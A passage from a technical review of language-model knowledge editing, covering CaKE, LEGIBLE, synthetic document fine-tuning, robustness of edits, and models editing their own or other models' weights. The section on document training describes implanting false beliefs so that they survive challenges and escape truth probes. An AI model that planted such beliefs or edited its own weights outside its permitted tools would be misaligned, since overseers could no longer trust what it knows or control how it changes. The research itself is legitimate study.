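CaKE fine-tunes the model with extra exercises that require it to use the edited fact. After an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, one exercise states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks which page mentions that person's country. The model has to recall the new citizenship and use it to choose the page. The loss is still cross-entropy on the answers, so CaKE differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its training data.

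### Writing the bridge instead of the answer

CaKE's lead shrinks or disappears when the questions are split by the position of the edited fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, points out that the edited fact comes last in most of MQuAKE's two-step questions. The correct answer to these questions is the new answer from the edit request, as in the question about Roccuzzo's husband, and plain fine-tuning gets 81–89% of them right. Some of that success may come from the overfitting described earlier.

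In the question about Florida, the edited fact comes first, and the training text need not contain the answer. Shi tested 213 questions of this type on Qwen2.5 7B, without letting the model write out its reasoning. The last two columns below cover facts that the model knew before the edit:

| Method | All two-step questions | Edited fact comes first | Same relation, other subjects | Unrelated facts |
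| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 75 | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 | 98 | 99 |
| LEGIBLE | 83 | 71 | 66 | 92 |

The unedited model answered 54% of the same 213 chains correctly on its original facts. AlphaEdit comes close to that rate, although it looks like the worst method in the first column. It fails when the edited subject is the bridge entity, because that subject does not appear in the question.

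Fine-tuned models often answer a two-step question with the result of the first step. After an edit that changed the origin of the band The Fireballs to England, both the fine-tuned and the CaKE model answered "England" when asked for the head of state of the country where the band originated. Shi measured the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity (the country, in this example) and found that neither method had moved it closer to the model's usual state for the new entity. When Shi replaced only that hidden state with the usual one, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55% for every fine-tuning method tested, which shows that the models could still take the second step when they had a usable state from the first.

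Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds representation matching to fine-tuning. For the Messi edit, let $h_t$ be the edited model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Lionel Messi's team", and let $e_t$ be the *original* model's hidden state at the end of "This is about Inter Miami", both at layer $t$. The objective is

$$L = L_{LM} + w\,(L_{read} + L_{keep}), \qquad L_{read} = \frac{\|h_t - e_t\|^2}{\|e_t\|^2}.$$

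The first term is the usual loss on the new fact and its paraphrases. $L_{keep}$ has the same form as $L_{read}$, but holds the phrases for three other players' teams at their original states. The weight $w$ is 3. To choose $t$, Shi blocked attention to the bridge from a given layer onwards and took the earliest layer at which the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers. For Qwen2.5, this was layer 24 of 28.

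Matching one person's state to another's would transfer too much, as with Darrieux and Agatha Christie. But here the phrase refers to the team, so everything the model knows about Inter Miami should carry over. The choice of target is essential, since accuracy across three models was only 15–23% with an unrelated entity.

LEGIBLE also did well on RippleEdits questions where the edited fact comes first, scoring between 49% and 63% on the three models, compared with about 30% for CaKE. The scores are somewhat generous because a question counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in a short output, for either of two forms of the question. Under a stricter rule, LEGIBLE's score on MQuAKE falls from 71% to 50%, though the unedited model's score also falls, from 54% to 35%.

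Its poor locality is a larger problem. After a single edit, the model gave wrong answers to a third of the questions about other subjects that it had previously answered correctly. In a smaller test, anchoring 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share of answers kept from 64% to 80%, still far below AlphaEdit's 98%.

None of this solves the problem of reversed facts. LEGIBLE trains the model so that the phrase "Lionel Messi's team" leads to Inter Miami, but it has no training term that makes "Inter Miami" lead to Messi. Yao and colleagues also leave reversed facts to later work.

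### When the request does not say what else should change

These tests assume that somebody knows which consequences are right. Messi's league follows from his team, but his country of residence doesn't, since a player can live across a border from the club. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this difficulty is common. For example, if a model has to learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, there is no single correct edited model, because both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country.

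A rational reader's conclusions also depend on their other beliefs and on the source of the claim, and an edit request usually contains neither. The consequences of extreme edits are even harder to determine. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese, or someone might have lied about the samples. Philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades without agreeing on a general rule for choosing between such possibilities.

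To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the consequences have exact probabilities. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata facts, with dependencies such as the effect of a person's university on their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on it, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to serve as the ideal reasoner. For a person $s$, it calculates the probability of an occupation $d$ by averaging over possible universities $u$:

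$$p(d \mid s) = \sum_u p(d \mid u)\,p(u \mid s).$$

The Bayesian model treats an edit request as many new observations (say, 1,000) of the person's university. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this raises the probability of the new university to 95% and leaves 5% for the old one. If 60% of the new university's graduates and 10% of the old one's are politicians, the probability that the person is a politician is $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or 57.5%.

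The researchers edited the transformer with rank-one fine-tuning and compared the two models on 5,000 cases. The transformer always learned the requested fact. But where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to the dependent question, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Its probabilities for those facts were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit. It also failed to accept sentences that said the new fact was true.

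The 1% is striking, but the reasoner is not the only sensible one. The formula predicts a person's occupation using nothing about them except their university, and ignores the corpus's direct statements about people's occupations. In one test case, the edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied, so by this formula she should change from a Hollywood producer to a politician. Someone who had often read that she was a producer might reasonably keep believing it. The researchers also tested only one editing method on a tiny transformer, and a larger model might do better.

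### Training on documents that presuppose the fact

Another way to handle an underspecified request is to write down the consequences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model generates thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the new fact is true, and the edited model trains on them as it would on ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a several-paragraph description of that world. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length.

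They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts that ranged from plausible news to obvious errors. To make the comparison fairer, they split each description into single-sentence claims for AlphaEdit and chose the most effective of 20 system prompts for each fact. They then measured what they call belief depth, how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

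One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model used this fact in distant contexts, the researchers asked it for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the model kept to the fact when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. For the internal test, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states, and applied it to the implanted fact.

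| Method | Distant contexts | Under challenge | Internal probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely used the fact | Failed | Poor |
| Prompting | Usually used it | Often gave it up | Mostly classed as true |
| Document training | Usually used it | Mostly kept it | Mostly classed as true |

Document training was less reliable for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. For more plausible facts, longer reasoning made little difference. For example, Qwen3 32B sometimes mentioned that 350 °F was the common advice but still answered 450 °F.

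Stricter probes also showed that implanted facts were not always stored like genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes detected most of them, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model rejects a fact, because the probe may respond to the style of the documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

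Document training uses the ordinary next-token loss, and its advantage comes from what the documents contain, including some of the edit's consequences, so the comparison doesn't show that one objective is better. Training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well than training on varied documents, so variety also matters.

### What document training costs

The standard recipe trains the model on 40,000 generated documents for one fact. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), these average about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues add an equal number of ordinary web documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses about 10 million tokens per belief. A LEGIBLE edit, by contrast, takes about 11 seconds on one graphics card.

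Even then, the model may not use what it has learned. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) found that models often recalled a fact when asked directly but did not use it during a task. They had more success after removing the web text and the special tag at the start of each document. Slocum and colleagues had added both to keep their models from bringing up the fact in answers to unrelated questions. Højmark and Scheurer's models also sometimes failed to end their answers and continued into nonsense, which happened in 2% to 10% of responses for one large model.

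Damage can also spread to the model's general sense of what exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3 14B on documents about AI systems with unusual behaviour, some of which mentioned invented companies. They then measured the probability the model gave to unrelated fictional things being real:

| Model | Tyrell Corporation | Harry Potter |
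| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3 | 1 |
| Document training | 53 | 55 |
| Grafting | 18 | 25 |

Their partial remedy is grafting, in which they train the model on the documents before it has learned to act as an assistant, then add the resulting weight change to the finished assistant. Grafting implanted five false facts slightly less strongly than ordinary document training (82 against 93 out of 100) but avoided 94% of the loss in capability. Tagging the documents also roughly halved the belief in fictional and made-up things, but it weakened the effects of the training. Slocum and colleagues used such tags, so their models probably had less of this problem.

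To avoid a separate training run for each fact, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, train one model on documents about thousands of facts. Each document is preceded by its fact in a marked field, so that the model learns to treat the field's contents as true. After training on 10,000 facts, Qwen3 8B acted on new facts without citing the field as its source in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. When challenged, it gave up the facts more easily than models trained on one fact each. The new fact also has to be included with every query, as with ordinary prompting.

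## How edited models cope with unfamiliar inputs

A classifier edited to handle snowy roads may work on clear photographs and fail on blurred ones. The edit itself may not hold for blurred snowy roads, or the classifier may have become worse at blurred images in general. Brown and colleagues measured both. Let $f'$ be the edited model, $\tilde D_{edit}$ a set of altered test images for the edit, and $\tilde D_{orig}$ a set of altered test images for the model's original task. The measures are the accuracies

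$$\operatorname{acc}(f', \tilde D_{edit}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{acc}(f', \tilde D_{orig}).$$

When the alteration is blur, $\tilde D_{edit}$ contains blurred vehicles on snow and $\tilde D_{orig}$ contains blurred images from every ImageNet class. Brown and colleagues report each result as a penalty, which is negative if robustness fell.

### Tests on image models

The experiments covered edits to VGG16, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP. Besides the snow edit, they included 136 style edits, each made by repainting one of 17 kinds of content, such as mountains, in one of eight styles, such as autumn trees. For CLIP, the edits improved accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and driving scenes (KITTI).

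The style edits were tested on images made unfamiliar by 19 kinds of corruption, including blur and weather effects, at five strengths. Tests of the original task used ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ordinary ImageNet photographs; ImageNet-R, which shows the objects as paintings, cartoons and other renditions; and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

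Every editing method tended to reduce robustness, but by different amounts. Rewriting makes a low-rank change to one layer. At every corruption strength, it reduced VGG16's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images less than training the whole layer did. On corrupted images that tested the edits themselves, rewriting also did better than methods that trained several layers.

The number of weights that can change is only part of the explanation. Direct low-rank editing restricts changes as tightly as rewriting does, but its edits held up worse on corrupted images. Rewriting's frozen target or its use of statistics from ordinary images could explain the difference.

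Editing different layers could give similar accuracy on the edit but reduce the model's robustness by different amounts, so a search that compares layers only on edit accuracy can pick one where editing does more harm to robustness.

The style edits used some images from ImageNet's validation set, which was a design flaw because ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of that set. The overlap averaged about 0.2% and never exceeded 1.04%. It would probably make the edited models look slightly better, so it is unlikely to explain the losses.

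The study dates from 2023 and covers only image models. Researchers have since tested related questions in language models, but none appear to have made a closely similar comparison of low-rank and larger changes under controlled corruption.

### Mixing old and edited weights

Brown and colleagues also proposed 1-layer interpolation, or 1-LI. It trains one layer on the edit, giving new weights $W'$, and then uses the mixture

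$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ the fully edited one. For any key $k$, the layer's output is

$$W_\alpha k = Wk + \alpha(W' - W)k,$$

so mixing scales down every change in the output, wanted or not, by the same factor. It can still help because a classifier's answer changes only when one class overtakes another. Take some made-up margins, where the margin is the score of the right class minus that of its strongest rival:

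| Input | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snowy road, target of the edit | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Unrelated clear photograph | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| The same photograph, blurred | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The full edit gets the blurred photograph wrong, although it shifts its margin no more than that of the clear one. Halfway, all three answers are right. A test on clear photographs would find no difference between the two settings. (In a real network the later layers are not linear, so margins need not move in straight lines.)

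As $\alpha$ rises, measured accuracy on the edit generally rises and accuracy on ImageNet falls. The curve relating the two bulges outward, so an intermediate $\alpha$ tends to keep more of both than a proportional trade-off would. Accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R also generally falls as $\alpha$ rises.

Mixing the weights of the whole network gave a better trade-off between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and the edit for MNIST and SVHN, while training a single later layer did better for KITTI. On corrupted ImageNet images, training some single layers beat training the whole network at the same $\alpha$. This held at every measured $\alpha$ for KITTI, but only near $\alpha = 1$ for the digit tasks.

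Brown and colleagues suggest that single-layer edits may therefore be more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicts. The evidence is only suggestive, because edits with the same $\alpha$ can differ in strength. A single-layer edit may keep more accuracy at $\alpha = 0.8$ simply because it has changed the model less.

The basic tradeoff also appears in language models. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, trained the MLP in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B on ZsRE edits, then averaged the result with the original weights and discarded the smallest changes. Reliability fell from 99.8% to 97.0%, while the score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, rose from 63.6 to 75.2, compared with 72.6 for the unedited model. In a separate comparison, averaging alone reached 74.7 and discarding small changes alone reached 62.0, so most of the gain came from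 averaging. CoQA is an ordinary benchmark, so these results confirm that averaging restores general ability but don't test its effect on robustness.

### Why sampled inputs cannot settle the question

The preservation term in ROME and MEMIT penalises $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})$, the average disturbance that the weight change $\Delta$ causes over sampled keys with second moments $C$. On new inputs whose keys have second moments $\tilde C$, the average disturbance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta\tilde C\Delta^{\top})$, which the objective does not penalise. This disturbance can be as large as the penalised quantity multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of $C^{-1/2}\tilde C C^{-1/2}$.

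In the worked example for ROME, four-fifths of the ordinary keys contained only the first feature. Suppose that after a shift four-fifths contain only the second:

| Second row of $\Delta$ | Ordinary inputs | Shifted inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, 1)$, ignoring $C$ | 5 | 5 |
| $(0.4, 1.6)$, using $C$ | 3.2 | 10.4 |

Both edits give the requested output exactly, but the one that is better on the sample does twice as much damage after the shift.

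Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found a similar pattern in language models. Editors usually take $C$ from Wikipedia, which contains little code or worked mathematics. After many edits, the models kept most of their encyclopedic knowledge but lost the ability to program and solve maths problems. OLMo 2's training data are public, so Kwon and colleagues could compare Wikipedia with a sample of the model's pretraining data as the source of $C$. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 35.2% with Wikipedia and 48.5% with the pretraining data, although the edits worked slightly less well with the pretraining data.

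The Moir method needs no external data. It starts with one random token, lets the model continue the text, and computes $C$ from the resulting keys. Without the random token, an instruction-tuned model tends to begin with chatbot phrases such as "Certainly!", and the sample is less varied. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3 8B in one batch, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.9% with Moir and 10.9% with $C$ computed from Wikipedia. After 5,000 sequential edits, it was 56.6% with Moir and 0.2% with Wikipedia.

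Each comparison used the same editing formula, so the difference came from the choice of sample. But Moir still protects only a sample. If a model rarely writes a certain kind of text, the sample will contain few keys for it, even if users often supply that kind of text.

Retrieved documents that contradict each other are another kind of unfamiliar input. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Qwen2.5 7B answered questions about unedited facts when given a correct, an outdated and a misleading document. It was right 59.2% of the time before editing, 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits and 47.1% after gentle low-rank training, which left its MMLU score unchanged. Every question came with misleading text, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller.

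### Edits that depend on how the question looks

Language models also raise the other question, whether the edit itself survives. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, varied the prompts after single CounterFact edits to a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often it gave the new answer, including with IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt:

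| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Simple rewording | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Edit prompt after text about the subject | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| The same, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| User doubts the new answer | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

The preceding text did not contain the old answer, so the model wasn't just copying it. Replacing the name with a pronoun badly hurt most methods, probably because the question no longer contains the decisive token or, for SERAC, the wording its classifier relies on. IKE handled nearly all the changes but abandoned the edited answer almost every time a user expressed doubt.

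Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 hold 50 conversations with models edited by MEMIT, using related topics to steer each conversation towards the new fact. The edited model went back to the old answer in 38% of the conversations, and in another 22% it denied the new answer without settling on either one.

### Why one key serves some wordings and not others

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the key. An edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica may fail for "Republic of Slovenia" because the key at the end of the longer name is different. ROME gives any key other than the edited one only a fraction of the intended shift, depending on how closely the two keys match under $C^{-1}$. For the edit to work, this fraction must be above some minimum for every wording of the subject and close to zero for every other subject. Making the shift larger lowers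 the minimum, but the fraction for other subjects must then be even closer to zero.

Suppose an edit concerns the basketball player Michael Jordan, and take $C$ to be the identity. These made-up keys have length close to one:

| Input | Key | Shift with ROME's key | Shift with $(1, 0.74)$ instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Michael Jordan" | $(1, 0)$ | 100% | 100% |
| A longer form of the name | $(0.3, 0.95)$ | 30% | 100% |
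| Another player | $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 60% | 1% |

If half of the intended shift is enough to change an answer, the edit fails to change the answer for the longer name and wrongly changes it for the other player. Making the shift two-thirds larger fixes the longer name, but the other player then gets as large a shift as Jordan did originally. The last column shows that a different vector could separate the cases, so the conflict comes from using the model's own key. A vector chosen with knowledge of the other wordings can sometimes avoid the conflict, but it has to be longer, which here increases the average disturbance by about half.

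Measurements on Llama 2 7B suggest that real keys vary this much. Rewording a name usually reduced the fraction from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt left it between 0.2 and 0.9. Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of edited subjects. The closest key to Michael Jordan's came from a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", as in Kobe Bryant.

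These results don't quite prove that unrelated subjects are closer than rewordings. The study reports similarity relative to the subject's own key for rewordings but raw scores for unrelated text, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A search through so many tokens is also designed to find extreme cases.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) finds instead that the subject's key is stable across prompt formats and that keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal. Changing the format around a name is a milder test than changing the name, which may explain much of the disagreement. The paper's criticism of $C^{-1}$ is that it magnifies small differences between keys. In the ROME example, lowering the rare feature of the key $(1,1)$ by 0.2 reduces the shift by 16% with $C$ and 10% without it. But lowering the common feature by 0.2 reduces the shift by only 4% with $C$, so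 dropping $C$ would make the edit more sensitive to that change.

Yan and colleagues' remedy, Robust Edit Pathway or REP, places a small trained adapter just before the edited matrix. A gate decides for each token whether to change its key. If it opens, the adapter moves the key towards the one used in the edit, so that different wordings retrieve the same value. These are the success rates on Llama 2 7B, without and with REP, for variations that the adapter had not seen in training:

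| Method | Reworded name | Shuffled name | Long context | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 89.8 → 91.3 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| MEMIT | 73.4 → 84.4 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 94.3 → 94.2 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 42.5 | 83.0 → 88.6 | 93.8 → 92.2 |

The study's largest reported gain, 66.4 points, is for shuffled names that the adapter had already seen. Since users rarely scramble the pieces of a name, the gains on reworded names matter more. Better coverage can also reduce locality. On Qwen2 7B, REP raised EMMET's success on unseen rewordings from 70.5% to 89.2% but cut locality from 92.5% to 76.4%. All these tests made one edit at a time.

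### Penalising variation across contexts

REP adjusts the key, while CoRE, from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, adjusts the search for the value. CoRE puts $N$ distracting texts in front of the edit prompt and adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i<j}\|h_i - h_j\|^2 = N\sum_i\|h_i - \bar h\|^2,$$

summed over several layers. Here $h_i$ is the hidden state after text $i$, and $\bar h$ is their average. The penalty is a form of representation matching, with the same prompt in different contexts as the inputs. It discourages a value that reaches the new answer in a different way after each text.

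To test it, the researchers built CHED, a benchmark that adds a related sentence before each CounterFact prompt. If the edit moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, the sentence might mention the iPhone. An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. These are results after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B:

| Method | No context | Word related to old answer | Old answer itself |
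| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 |
| With CoRE's texts only | 92.7 | 80.1 | 49.8 |
| With texts and penalty | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 |

Most of the gain in the middle column comes from the more varied texts, while most of the gain in the last column comes from the penalty. Locality was nearly the same for both methods, at 34.7% for MEMIT and 34.8% for CoRE. The last column probably understates how well both methods work, because a model can give the new answer correctly and still mention the old one when the context has just brought it up.

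Success also fell when the sentence with the related word came from the user instead of preceding the prompt as plain text, from 86.5% to 73.9% for MEMIT and from 93.8% to 84.9% for CoRE. Scores in this test are higher because it checked only ten tokens. In a later CHED test in *SUIT*, the average score over six kinds of context was 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for SUIT. With the old answer in the context, MEMIT scored 73.6% in that test but 46.4% in the CoRE study, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

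Edits that insert longer passages can have the opposite problem and work only in their original context. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models recalled facts from late in an edited passage less well than facts from its beginning. The next-token loss trains the model on each sentence with all the earlier ones in context, but users usually ask questions without that text. When the researchers put the original text before the question, the probability of the correct answer rose again.

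## Editing skills and behaviour rather than facts

A request such as "stop repeating yourself" has no subject. It applies to any prompt that might make the model repeat itself, so ROME and MEMIT have no single key to target. A small edit can still work if these prompts have something in common inside the network that someone can find.

### Removing a repetition loop

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that reasons at length before it answers. It often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a fault described in its model card. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a far larger OpenAI model, to make Qwen better at mathematics without gradients or training, an approach they call weight-space programming. Astra could run Python code on Qwen's weights and use 50 forward passes, each a run of Qwen on a batch of texts or practice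 problems.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes how Astra made the edit:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran the small model on all eight texts and averaged the hidden states at one layer, separately for the looping and the productive texts.
3. It took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length one. This gave a "loop direction" $u$.
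4. It weakened or reversed what the MLP layers add along $u$, by changing columns $w_j$ of their second matrix:

$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer adds anything along $u$. At $\alpha = 6$, a column that used to add 1 unit of $u$ adds −5 units, which pushes the model away from looping.

The total change to a matrix is $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, with $v_j = -\alpha\,u^{\top}w_j$ for the edited columns and zero for the rest. ROME's update has the same rank-one form. For a key $k$, the output moves by $(v^{\top}k)\,u$, so $v$ decides which inputs trigger the edit. ROME computes that vector from the subject's key. Astra had no such key, and chose the columns and $\alpha$ by trial and error on practice problems:

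| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 9 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48 |
| A random direction instead of $u$ | 12.5 |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55 |

Each test used a fresh batch of problems, so small differences may be chance. The last row is the final edit. Each column has 1,024 entries, so it covers $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model. These are the results on standard benchmarks, including IFEval, a test of following instructions:

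| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The edit stopped repetition and added no mathematical knowledge. The share of MATH-500 answers that the model finished rose by 59.9 points, more than enough to explain the 40.2-point gain in accuracy. Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that this model's accuracy rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

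Changing the settings may recover much of the same ability. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that Carlos Toledo ran the unedited model with its reasoning mode off and the manufacturer's recommended settings, and it scored 44% on MATH-500. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with 48.1%, but the result suggests that 7.9% understates what the model could already do.

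It is also unclear how reliably the search would work if repeated. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues made only one run for each budget of forward passes, and that more passes did not always help. With 25 passes, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the successful run took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage.

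Astra relied on writing code and running the model to edit Qwen, and did not find the fault by reading raw numbers. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, separates the experiments by the tools they allowed. Astra repaired a much smaller network without tools. This network, a controller with 172,000 weights, had to back a car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 attempts. After Astra saw one recorded failure and changed 3.5% of the weights, the controller succeeded in all 1,024 tests.

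### The same edit as a written objective

Most of Astra's search went into choosing $v$, which took about eight hours. Barry replaced this part with a linear program. It uses keys $k_t$ from tokens inside loops, the set $R$, and from tokens well before any loop, the set $P$:

$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^{\top}k_t \le -\delta \ \text{ for } t \in R, \qquad |v^{\top}k_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } t \in P.$$

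The two constraints serve as the usual edit and preservation terms. The constraint on $R$ requires $v$ to push at least $\delta$ away from the loop direction, and the constraint on $P$ keeps the push on ordinary reasoning below $\varepsilon$. Minimising the absolute values of the entries of $v$ makes most of them zero. No $v$ satisfies every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalises them.

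Barry's edit, using Astra's direction and layers, changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. It scored 47.8% with a direction computed from the model's own looping and productive text. Each linear program took about a minute to solve. The comparison slightly favours the linear program, because it was already known which layers to edit and that a push along one direction would work.

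Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They show that the edit is a form of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states at run time. In this edit, the strength of the addition depends on the input, and they improved the edit further by training the vector that sets this strength. They also note that the prompt had already told Astra that looping might be a problem. In their account, Astra contributed a good choice of known techniques, especially the short synthetic texts, which gave a better direction than the model's real answers.

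The edit's trigger is imprecise. In four recorded loops, TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* found that the edit's push was only two to four times as strong inside the loop as in the rest of the same answer, so ordinary reasoning also gets a substantial push.

The tests also don't fully justify the name "loop direction". Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Removing a direction could likewise have a different effect from reversing it at five times the strength, and the only way to find out is to test the edited model.

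### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had Qwen3.5 27B edit itself, a process they call self-rewriting. A session starts with a report on how the model fails at practice math problems. In each turn, the model runs code on its weights, reads its hidden states, or answers practice problems with and without its current edit. It has 20 forward passes and 200 code runs.

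The software blocks gradients and optimisers, as well as changes to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer. It also blocks edits that only rescale a whole matrix, since these would act like a change in how randomly the model picks words. However, the tools include a ready-made function for weakening one direction in a matrix, so the model did not have to invent that kind of edit.

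To judge an edit, the original and edited models answer the same $m$ problems $n$ times each, with the same random seeds. The estimated gain is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(g^{1}_{ij} - g^{0}_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $g$ is 1 for a correct answer that finishes within the token limit and 0 otherwise, with superscript 1 for the edited model. Because both models face the same problems, differences in difficulty cancel out.

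In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model first removed a direction at layer 56. In one test, this turned six right answers wrong and only one wrong answer right, so the model dropped that edit. At layer 8, it compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones and removed 5% of the direction between them. This edit came out ahead in three tests, by 4 answers to 2, 6 to 5, and 14 to 4.

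Accuracy in these tests rose by 7.3 points, but on 490 unseen problems it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The session's tests reused some problems that had been used to find the edit. They also capped answers at 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384, which presumably left more unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

The 6.6-point gain came from a stricter procedure. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it once on reserved problems that the model cannot read during the session. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best of the three raised accuracy on the 490 problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Every session began from the original weights, so these gains are not cumulative.

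The best edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running memory of earlier tokens, and the bias affects how quickly that memory fades, so the edit may simply make the model's earlier repetitions fade sooner. It is more like changing a global setting than repairing a faulty part. A comparison with better decoding settings would be as useful here as it was for the small Qwen model.

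### Repairing a damaged copy

A session on an undamaged model may fail because there was nothing to fix, so Fan and colleagues also created a fault. They overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the usual weights, which cut accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They then had the undamaged 27B model work on the damaged copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

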